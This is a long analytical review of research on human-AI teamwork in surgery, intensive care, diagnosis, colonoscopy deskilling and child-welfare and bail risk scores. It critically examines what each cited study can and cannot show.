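For protamine, a simpler solution could be for the surgeon to always say "slowly, over ten minutes" and wait for the anaesthetist to repeat it. Surgical teams already use a fixed pause before the first incision, which studies cited in *The Cognitive Relevance of a Formal Pre-incision Time-out in Surgery* have linked to fewer errors and deaths. A coach would be more valuable for misunderstandings nobody has foreseen, but the 2021 program can't detect those because it only chooses between plans the researchers have listed. They also gave it the exact rules that generated the simulated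 behaviour, so its recall would probably be lower with real people.

### Coaching players and judging scripts

In *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), the next version of the coach learned its rules from 40 volunteers, who played two online games and marked where they were heading. This gave the program examples of how goals relate to movements. Another 60 people then played the games, half of them with coaching. The paper's two-member teams each consisted of one person and a simulated robot.

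In the first game, the player and the robot had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck. They had to lift each box together, but each saw only part of the map and they couldn't communicate, so they might end up waiting at different boxes. In the second game, they had to rescue seven flood victims before time ran out. Socratic saw the whole map and estimated where each of them was going. It stepped in when

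expected score with the best shared plan − expected score with the current plans > cost of interrupting + safety margin

The game then paused and a message recommended what to do, which the player could ignore.

Coached players scored 90.8 in the box game, compared with 78.6 for the others, so they finished about 12 time steps sooner even after a deduction for each interruption. In the flood game, they rescued 6.1 victims, compared with 5.3 for the others. Socratic interrupted an average of 3.9 times in the box game and 2.3 times in the flood game.

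Since the comparison was randomised, the coaching very probably caused these gains. But they may not carry over to operating rooms, where surgeons and anaesthetists can talk to each other and no sensor system captures everything. Socratic's messages combined a pause with the best plan, so the experiment can't show whether a pause alone would help. That matters because a surgical coach might detect that two people have different plans without knowing which is right.

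Language models could detect mismatches between team members' mental models from what they say. Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 24 conversations between a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a perfusionist, half of them containing a mismatch. Specialists rejected four scripts as unrealistic, and the researchers dropped a fifth because the specialists disagreed with its label. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both classified all 19 remaining scripts correctly.

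The two models did much worse at judging how serious a mismatch was. Of the nine scripts with a mismatch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the specialists on three and GPT-4o on five. Guessing randomly among low, moderate and high would get three right on average. This is a problem because Dias and colleagues want the coach to suggest a pause when a mismatch is serious.

The perfect score on the easier question is weak evidence of how the models would perform in real operations. One of the two models wrote the scripts and had been instructed to make them show a mismatch, and the dropped script may have been the hardest to classify. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably judge severity better. But in the protamine example, the surgeon and the trainee may say nothing that reveals their different plans, in which case no model could detect the mismatch from their conversation.

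### Measuring teamwork in real operations

Research on real operations has so far only measured teamwork. Harari, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Analysis of Surgical Video Recordings to Assess Nontechnical Skills*, used software to track people's movements in videos of 30 heart operations. Some features of these movements correlated with experts' ratings of skills such as communication and leadership. This might help a hospital decide which teams need training, but it doesn't show when two team members have different plans for the next drug.

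Even people who watch a recording find it hard to say where teamwork went wrong. *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics* (De Luca, Longa and Passerini, 2026) used recordings of clinical staff performing robotic knee replacements on an artificial patient. Annotators watched six-minute clips and picked the moment that had harmed teamwork most. They blamed communication most often (28%), followed by failures to monitor the situation (23%). But for two thirds of these judgments, they rated their confidence at only 1 or 2 out of 5. An AI coach trained on these labels would learn to reproduce uncertain judgments.

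The coach does not appear to have advised a team during a real operation in any study published by early December 2026. The project's US government grant was due to end in August 2026, according to a presentation by the Zenati Lab.

### What intensive-care teams did after consulting a ventilator

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, studied larger teams with a machine that hospitals already use. They observed 45 four-person teams of intensive-care physicians and nurses at a Swiss hospital treating a mannequin for a heart attack, severe injuries or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that automatically adjusts a patient's breathing support using measurements such as oxygen level and lung mechanics, but offers no diagnosis. Every participant had worked with it for at least six months.

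A trained observer classified 9,850 actions and remarks from the videos. Two physicians scored each team's treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams into a better and a weaker half. They calculated whether certain behaviours came directly after others more or less often than chance would predict. Positive numbers in the table mean more often, and negative numbers mean less often. Numbers above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

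| Team gets information from | What comes next | Better teams | Weaker teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | A new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Ventilator | Someone voices a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Teammate | A new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Teammate | Someone voices a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people who had just taken information from the ventilator were more likely to suggest a new explanation or challenge what the team was doing. The weaker teams showed no reliable link. They consulted the ventilator about as often, so the teams differed in what they did next. The contrast between better and weaker teams is fairly clear for challenges, but for new explanations the two estimates, 3.01 and 1.55, are close enough that the difference could be chance. The calculation also treats the events as independent, although they came from only 45 teams, so all these numbers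 are probably less certain than they look.

The results fit the idea of transactive memory, since a team that knows what information the ventilator holds can use it at the right moment. But Bienefeld and colleagues only observed the teams, so they can't show that the ventilator caused the new ideas. A physician who already suspects a collapsed lung may check the ventilator before announcing her suspicion. On the video, the reading would seem to prompt the hypothesis, even though she had it before she looked. A sudden drop in the patient's oxygen could also prompt both the check and the hypothesis. And skilled clinicians may be better at both treating the patient and interpreting the ventilator, which would produce the link in the better teams even if the ventilator didn't contribute to their success.

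The negative numbers for teammates may have an equally ordinary explanation. The analysis counted only the next event, which is usually the answer when somebody asks a colleague a question. It would have missed a new idea that came two remarks later.

An experiment could test this by keeping the ventilator running for every team but hiding its display from a random half. If the teams that could see the display raised more doubts and treated the patient better, the information would be the likely cause. A third group with an ordinary monitor would show whether the effect depended on the AI or whether any new reading would produce it.

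### Rank and speaking up

Even when people notice an error, they may keep quiet because they doubt their own knowledge, fear embarrassment or want to avoid conflict. Rank makes it harder to speak up. De Luca and colleagues note that clear authority helps a surgical team coordinate under time pressure, but a dominant leader may discourage others from raising concerns, and deferential staff may leave errors unchallenged.

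Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that a machine could make it easier to disagree. A nurse who says "the ventilator shows rising pressure" takes less personal risk than one who tells a senior physician that he is wrong. This is plausible, but their study didn't measure why people spoke. They also warn that staff might hide behind the technology and stop voicing their own doubts. A nurse's vague worry may be important even when she has no reading to point to.

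An AI coach would also have to account for rank. If it warned the whole room that the trainee might be about to give protamine too fast, it would embarrass him in front of the surgeon, often over a false alarm. A private message would spare him, but if he was sure of the wrong plan, he could dismiss it without anyone else knowing. It might be better for the coach to ask everyone how they plan to give the drug, because the surgeon would have to answer too and the coach wouldn't have to identify who is wrong. Neither the simulations nor the games tested who should receive the message.

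### How recording may change what people say

The coach would need cameras, microphones and perhaps heart-rate monitors, and staff might behave differently around them. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled surveys of people filmed for research in various settings. About 48% had noticed the camera, 19% had concerns about it and 15% said they had changed their behaviour. If each member of a seven-person team independently had a 15% chance of changing their behaviour, at least one person would do so in 68% of teams. But several studies found that people grew more comfortable over time. These figures are uncertain because the studies differed widely and people may not notice, or admit, that they acted differently.

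Many of the worries about recording operations are about how hospitals will use the recordings. *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* surveyed nurses in Ontario about a system that records operations for later review. One nurse saw it as "a way to punish team members", and another expected colleagues to become anxious and distracted. These comments came from an open question that only nine of the 50 participants answered, so they can't show how common such fears are. According to *Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision*, Danish staff were neutral or positive about recording, while Canadian staff worried more about data safety and lawsuits. In Groningen, Wietzorrek and colleagues promised complete confidentiality, but some anaesthetists who agreed to be filmed still refused to wear a heart monitor.

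Recording teams could directly affect the coach's accuracy. The 2021 program treats silence as a sign that the trainee has the wrong plan, so it will raise more false alarms if trainees talk less because of the microphones. It will also miss real mismatches if they learn to say the expected phrases for the recording. A trial could isolate the effect of the coaching by recording every team and switching the coach on for a random half. Measuring the effect of the recording itself would require a different comparison.

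Recording also has benefits that don't depend on live coaching. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared video of 45 gynaecological operations with the medical records and found a clear discrepancy between the two in how teams had carried out the safety checklist. Researchers interviewed staff at three large US academic centres that had installed a recording system with AI analysis. The researchers concluded that the system may be more useful for studying communication and training than rare complications, according to Medical Dialogues' *Gaps between surgeon expectations and real world effects of intraoperative artificial intelligence*.

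### Which intensive-care work to hand over

The coach leaves the work to the team, whereas Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, 2024) asked which tasks an AI should take over or assist with. They surveyed 19 data scientists in three rounds, showing them the group's answers between rounds, and interviewed 61 clinicians (25 physicians and 36 nurses). The table shows the percentage of data scientists who agreed on each arrangement in the final round.

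| Task | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Automate it (73%) | Automate it, if nobody has to watch the AI |
| Writing records | AI could do it, but a person makes it more reliable (90%) | Automate most of it and check for errors |
| Analysing medical data | AI could do it, but a person makes it more reliable (100%) | AI analyses, clinicians decide whether to follow it |
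| Prescribing treatment | AI assists, a person is always needed (90%) | AI may warn or advise, but must not start treatment |
| Diagnosis | AI could assist (90%), but 47% opposed using it | AI assists, clinicians decide |
| Talking with patients | No AI | No AI |

The percentages don't fit 19 respondents. For example, the paper counts two experts as 18.2%, which would mean only 11 answered. The table also records opinions about what would work, and nobody tested these arrangements on patients.

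Data scientists and clinicians disagreed most about diagnosis. Some data scientists worried about biased models, and others thought AI would take away the part of the job that makes someone a doctor. The clinicians didn't share that worry about their status, and were more concerned that AI would treat every patient in a standardised way. One nurse pointed out that a patient with a blood pressure of 60 may feel fine while another with the same reading has collapsed.

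Like Fitts and his colleagues, the clinicians preferred to leave monitoring to machines. But a nurse complained that current AI systems created "double effort", because staff still had to do the monitoring themselves. Automation would save her time only if it were reliable enough to leave alone. Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that clinicians must be able to interpret and control an AI if they are to be responsible for its results. Where they can't, the paper suggests shifting legal responsibility to another party, such as the AI's supplier.

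## When the advice is wrong, and when the machine is taken away

Clinicians can take responsibility for an AI's results only if they notice when it is wrong. Most trials have counted the errors the AI happened to make, which gives few chances to see how people cope with them. Some researchers have instead deliberately shown clinicians bad advice, and others have measured how well clinicians work once the AI is switched off.

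### Nurses and misleading predictions

In June 2025, the systems engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results of ten past patients on a screen and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant high concern for the patients who had an emergency and low concern for the others.

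AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the measure is how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would close it. After a 120% loss, they would rate the other patients 0.6 points higher than the emergencies.

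The AI did badly on some patients whom participants judged easily by themselves. A team should be able to correct the AI in such cases, but participants who saw a misleading prediction usually misjudged these patients too. Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and that participants were not just leaving the decision to the AI. It is hard to distinguish these two explanations using ratings alone.

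Most participants were undergraduates, and none of them could see the patient. The losses might be smaller in a hospital, where ward nurses can check the patient themselves, but they have no reason to do so if they believe a reassuring prediction.

The three researchers argue that hospitals should test people and AI together before using a system, and should report separately on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. An average can hide the failures. For example, if the AI gives its best kind of prediction for nine patients in ten and its worst for the tenth, the midpoints of the ranges above (a 60% gain and a 108% loss) give an average improvement of 43%, although the nurses do no better than guessing for one patient in ten. With these figures, the average stays positive as long as the AI is right for more than about 64% of patients.

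Such a test measures how people respond to a failure, not how often failures happen, and a hospital needs to know both. Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against simply patching each failure that a test reveals, because no test covers every situation and a patch can introduce new faults. They are developing software for this kind of testing, so they have an interest in its adoption, but the argument doesn't depend on their method.

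### Doctors trained to question the model

Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained doctors, like students, are easily misled. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

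The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of them could read GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could read versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the cases. Using the advice was optional, and the doctors could also consult their normal references. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI.

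| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores cover all six cases, including three without inserted errors, so they understate the effect of a single piece of bad advice. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, and the three with inserted errors were no harder, the doctors given flawed advice got about 62% of the flawed cases right, compared with about 90% for the other group. Doctors therefore reached the correct diagnosis more often than not despite the bad advice, though some may never have read it.

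The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It does show that flawed advice led to worse diagnoses than correct advice, but that would be true of any adviser doctors listen to. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial also can't show how many mistakes the course prevented, if any, only that it didn't prevent all of them.

GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The error rate matters more, because half of the cases in this trial contained an error, while a current model might make one in a much smaller share of ordinary cases. Doctors would then be misled less often, but they might also be less alert to the errors that remained.

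### Surgeons grading the answers of five models

Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, asked whether senior specialists can spot flaws when assessing answers is their only task. Three heart surgeons wrote 15 difficult scenarios with reference answers. Five language models answered the scenarios, and five other surgeons rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. For each answer, they replied yes or no to ten questions on matters such as patient safety and invented facts. They then saw the reference answers and could change their ratings.

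They changed 7.57% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. Leon and colleagues conclude that accepting flawed answers was the main failure. A January 2026 abstract of the same study, *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, suggests that accepting weak models' answers too readily may be more dangerous than inaccuracy alone.

However, the surgeons gave many more approvals than rejections, so they had more approvals to withdraw. The average scores on the ten questions imply that 66% to 86% of the first ratings were approvals. The surgeons therefore withdrew about 9% to 11% of their approvals and 8% to 18% of their rejections, which is little evidence that they were more credulous than dismissive.

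Wrong approvals may still do more harm, because a surgeon might act on an answer she has approved. On the five questions that counted most towards the score, which included patient safety, the surgeons changed 10.16% of ratings from yes to no and 3.68% from no to yes.

It is also unclear how many of the first ratings were mistakes. The five surgeons' agreement was 0.08 at first and 0.13 after they read the reference answers, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Several treatments may have been acceptable in the same scenario, and the reference answers may have anchored the surgeons even though they were told to use their own judgment. The surgeons also graded the answers without using them to make decisions.

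The best of the five models, OpenAI's o1, received a yes for patient safety in 60% of ratings. All five are now old, and a newer model would probably do better. The study is still a reason to be cautious about having one expert approve a model's answer, because another expert might well have rejected it.

### Polish endoscopists after AI arrived

AI that gives correct advice can also cause a problem if its users lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used such software and in 40.4% when they did not. Most of the gain came from adenomas smaller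 than 10 millimetres.

In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics had introduced it. Across 1,443 procedures, 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

If about half of the procedures came before the introduction, the data would fit a true fall of about 1 to 11 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because procedures by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

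Nobody assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed over the same period. In later Norwegian data, endoscopists working without AI found polyps of 5 millimetres or more in 55% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 28% of patients with symptoms. If surveillance patients made up a smaller share of those the Polish clinics examined without AI after its introduction, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not. But to explain the whole six-point fall, that share would have had to drop by about 23 percentage points, with patients with symptoms taking their place. The researchers would probably have noticed such a large shift.

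A heavier workload or shorter examinations could also lower detection. A control group of endoscopists who never received the software would have revealed changes that affected everyone.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, and so searched less actively when it was off. An eye-tracking study cited in the Norwegian research found that endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when they used such software. Such a habit might disappear quickly, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

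### A Norwegian trial with the AI removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

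| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps with AI, but neither group differed significantly from its starting point after the software was removed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were then 7% lower than at the start (confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher). The fall in the Polish study amounts to about 27% lower odds. A lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors. A smaller one remains possible, though, and the two studies counted different growths.

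The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but most of the apparent rise comes from which doctors performed the procedures. Three of the doctors with low detection rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period. After the researchers accounted for differences between doctors, the odds of detection were only 3% higher than at the start. These doctors were also still learning, and their first and last periods were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary experience could have hidden some loss.

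Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. They suggest that any loss of performance may fade once doctors stop using the software. If the loss faded within a few weeks, an average over a hundred or more procedures might not show it. Comparing each doctor's first unaided procedures with later ones would be a better test.

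Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, so using it was unlikely to erode their skills. They did no better with it than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

Timing alone probably doesn't explain the different results. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection in procedures without AI held steady after the software was introduced. That study ran for three years, so growing experience could also have masked a loss there. None of these later studies replicated the fall in detection seen in Poland, and *Augmentation or erosion* describes the evidence for harm from relying on AI as too limited to establish how large or lasting the harm is.

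The practical effect of any loss depends on how often doctors work without the software. If a clinic gained 14 points with AI, as in the randomised trial, and lost 6 points without it, it would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as it used AI in more than 30% of procedures. A clinic whose doctors gain nothing from the software, like the experienced Norwegians, would have no gain to offset a loss.

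### Explanations can make wrong advice convincing

Many developers add explanations so clinicians can check an AI's reasoning. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase trust in the AI but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations.

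This happens even when the explanation reveals the fault. In an experiment that Michigan Engineering described in 2023, a deliberately biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age, such as low bone density. Its predictions, shown without explanations, lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations highlighted areas outside the lungs, a sign of the fault, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. In the nursing experiment, too, the AI's notes on the data made little difference once participants saw its prediction in a solid red bar.

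Novices seem to be most at risk from wrong advice. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

A study of skin diseases published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 compared people without medical training with primary care clinicians. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the untrained people trusted a language model's explanations whether or not the explanations were correct, and found vague ones more convincing. Incorrect advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw only the model's prediction. Clinical knowledge can protect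 against bad advice in some tasks, but it did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan.

The best evidence in favour of explanations is the GPT-4 experiment in which radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped the radiologists spot the model's errors. But when the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) as with a brief answer (30.6%). They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was flawed and 90.8% when it was sound, which suggests they didn't check the reasoning closely.

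Radiologists did worse with lists of five possible diagnoses. When the first suggestion was wrong, they followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a long list seems complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. But the errors in each format fell on different patients, and some may have been more convincing than others. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning.

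### Judging first and showing uncertainty

The skin study also gives some support for judging a case before seeing the AI's output. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. The researchers suggest interfaces that make users commit to an initial answer.

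Making people follow all advice less often improves decisions only when the advice was doing more harm than good. The radiologists reading knee scans committed to their own judgment first, then rejected most of the AI's useful corrections. In the trial that varied who judged first, total scores did not detectably differ. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Having people judge first therefore makes the most sense where the machine is often wrong or its errors are especially dangerous. It does more harm where the machine is much more accurate than the person.

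Showing the machine's uncertainty could, in principle, let clinicians discount only the doubtful advice, but results so far are disappointing. The nurses saw a percentage and still followed misleading predictions, and the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no measurable benefit, on average, from showing the AI's confidence. A confidence figure can warn people only if it is lower when the machine is wrong. A model that misses a slow rise in heart rate may report a low risk without indicating any uncertainty.

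The Ohio State University team therefore wants machines to show people where the machine's assessment of a situation doesn't match reality, even when the machine can't detect the mismatch. The nurses already had the patient's raw data on the screen, so a better design would have to do more than put those data beside the prediction. It would have to make any conflict between the two much harder to overlook.

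### Practising without the machine

Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy to try for deskilling, but the colonoscopy studies did not test it. The Polish endoscopists were still performing some procedures without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the software caused the fall, that unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors may have recovered their skills during a longer period without AI, but the results can't show that they had lost any.

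Unaided practice may also teach little without feedback, since an endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually doesn't find out. A clinic could run the software silently during some procedures and, just before the examination ended, show the doctor what it had marked so they could look again. The doctor would have to search without help, and the patient would still benefit from what the software detected. A trial could randomly assign endoscopists to this schedule or to constant AI support, then compare how many adenomas each group found with the software off.

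## Child-welfare screeners and judges who can overrule a risk score

Researchers in those experiments misled nurses and doctors on purpose, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally misled child-welfare staff who were deciding which families to investigate. Their decisions, and those of judges who set bail, show whether people can improve on an algorithm when they have more information about a case than it does.

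### A wrong score on the screen

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. The caller describes the current concern, and county databases hold hundreds of facts about the family's past, such as earlier reports and criminal records. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has condensed those records into a score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and another whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

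After the launch, some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners had seen up to December 2017 with recalculated ones. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so. The researchers excluded reports that the county must investigate by law, leaving 11,802 reports.

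Screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but after the launch they chose more of the high-risk ones. Among families whose recalculated score required a supervisor's approval, they investigated 71%, up from 58%.

Screeners were also less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, especially when it was too low. Among families shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the screeners' concern was often justified. Screeners investigated 66% of all families that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

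The fault affected the score but not the databases, so screeners who looked up a family could still see the earlier reports that the tool had missed. They had also heard the call and learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who start work with the score already in place would catch as many errors. A working tool would have used the missing facts, so these were not broken-leg cases. The study shows that people can catch a malfunction, but not that they improve on an algorithm that works.

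Some scores also differed because the records had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation could itself lead to such a change, and the screeners would then seem to have sensed a risk that the county recorded only because they had sent someone to look. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

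### The gap between Black and white children

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that Allegheny's screeners reduced the racial disparities that the tool would have produced alone. The county then sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

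| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The screeners kept the gap well below what the tool alone would have produced, but it was almost the same as before they had the tool. The simulated rule would also have investigated 58% of all children, more than the screeners did. That explains only part of its wider gap, because the gap was still 11.7 points at the stricter threshold for mandatory investigation, which 26% of children reached.

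The corrected data reversed the accuracy comparison. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which was more accurate. They add that screeners were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the family's history and on particular risk factors, and lacked context. They were unlikely to change their decisions to match the score. They may have given these reasons partly to justify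 decisions they had already made.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A deeper problem with the accuracy figures from Allegheny is that the county can hardly remove a child from a home that no investigator visits, so a decision to close a report tends to look correct whatever is happening to the child. Courts have a similar problem, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

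Information that only the judge has can bias a comparison. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records and therefore the same risk score, but 40 of them show a warning sign that only the judge knows about, such as a threat to a witness.

| What the judge knows | Defendants | Would offend if released | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 60 | 6 | Release |
| Warning sign | 40 | 20 | Detain |

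A researcher who has only the court's data sees 6 offences among 60 released defendants, a rate of 10%. If she assumes that the other 40 would have offended at the same rate because they have the same score, she will expect only 4 offences from them. The judge will seem to have jailed 36 harmless people, and a machine that released all 100 will seem to lead to 10 offences, when it would actually lead to 26. The bias can also favour the judge if judges tend to detain the safer defendants by mistake, because those they release will make the whole group look more dangerous than it is.

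Researchers can reduce this bias when courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a second judge gets a similar group and releases 20 of the 40 defendants with a warning sign, while a third releases 30 of them. There are then 16 offences among the second judge's 80 released defendants (20%) and 21 among the third judge's 90 (23.3%). Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 26.7%, close to the true 26%. Using the first two judges instead would give 30%, so the method works best when some judges release nearly everyone.

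### Hospital records in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided much of the problem by using hospital records, which can reveal harm to a child whether or not anyone investigates the family. Their randomised trial covered 4,681 children reported to a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, and for a random half of the households they could also see a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted removal from home using mainly the family's history, and did not use the current allegation.

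With the score available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). An index of six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.046).

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer of these hospital visits than the children passed over by teams without the score, although this difference also fell just short of significance. Custody, siblings and recent changes came up more often in meeting notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score did not have to piece together the family's history, so they could concentrate on how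 the new allegation fitted it.

The law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom only the workers would have investigated would be no worse off without a visit, which favours the algorithm. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the simulated algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence of augmentation and weaker evidence of complementarity.

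### One judge in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and his collaborators describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of risk scores in real criminal cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release arrested people on their promise to return or require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a simple formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

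Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from this trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and in 76% when the judge could.

Random assignment let the researchers compare errors despite the unseen outcomes, because about the same number of people in each group would have missed court if released without bail. If the judge released 10 more of these people without bail in one group, the judge must have required bail from about 10 fewer of them there. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total in either.

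Seeing the recommendation did not detectably change the judge's errors, so the trial found no augmentation. The researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits on the errors of the algorithm alone, but these showed that it would have required bail more often than the judge did from people who would have behaved well without bail. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the algorithm. A current model given only those facts would lack the same information, but one that could also read the police report might do better.

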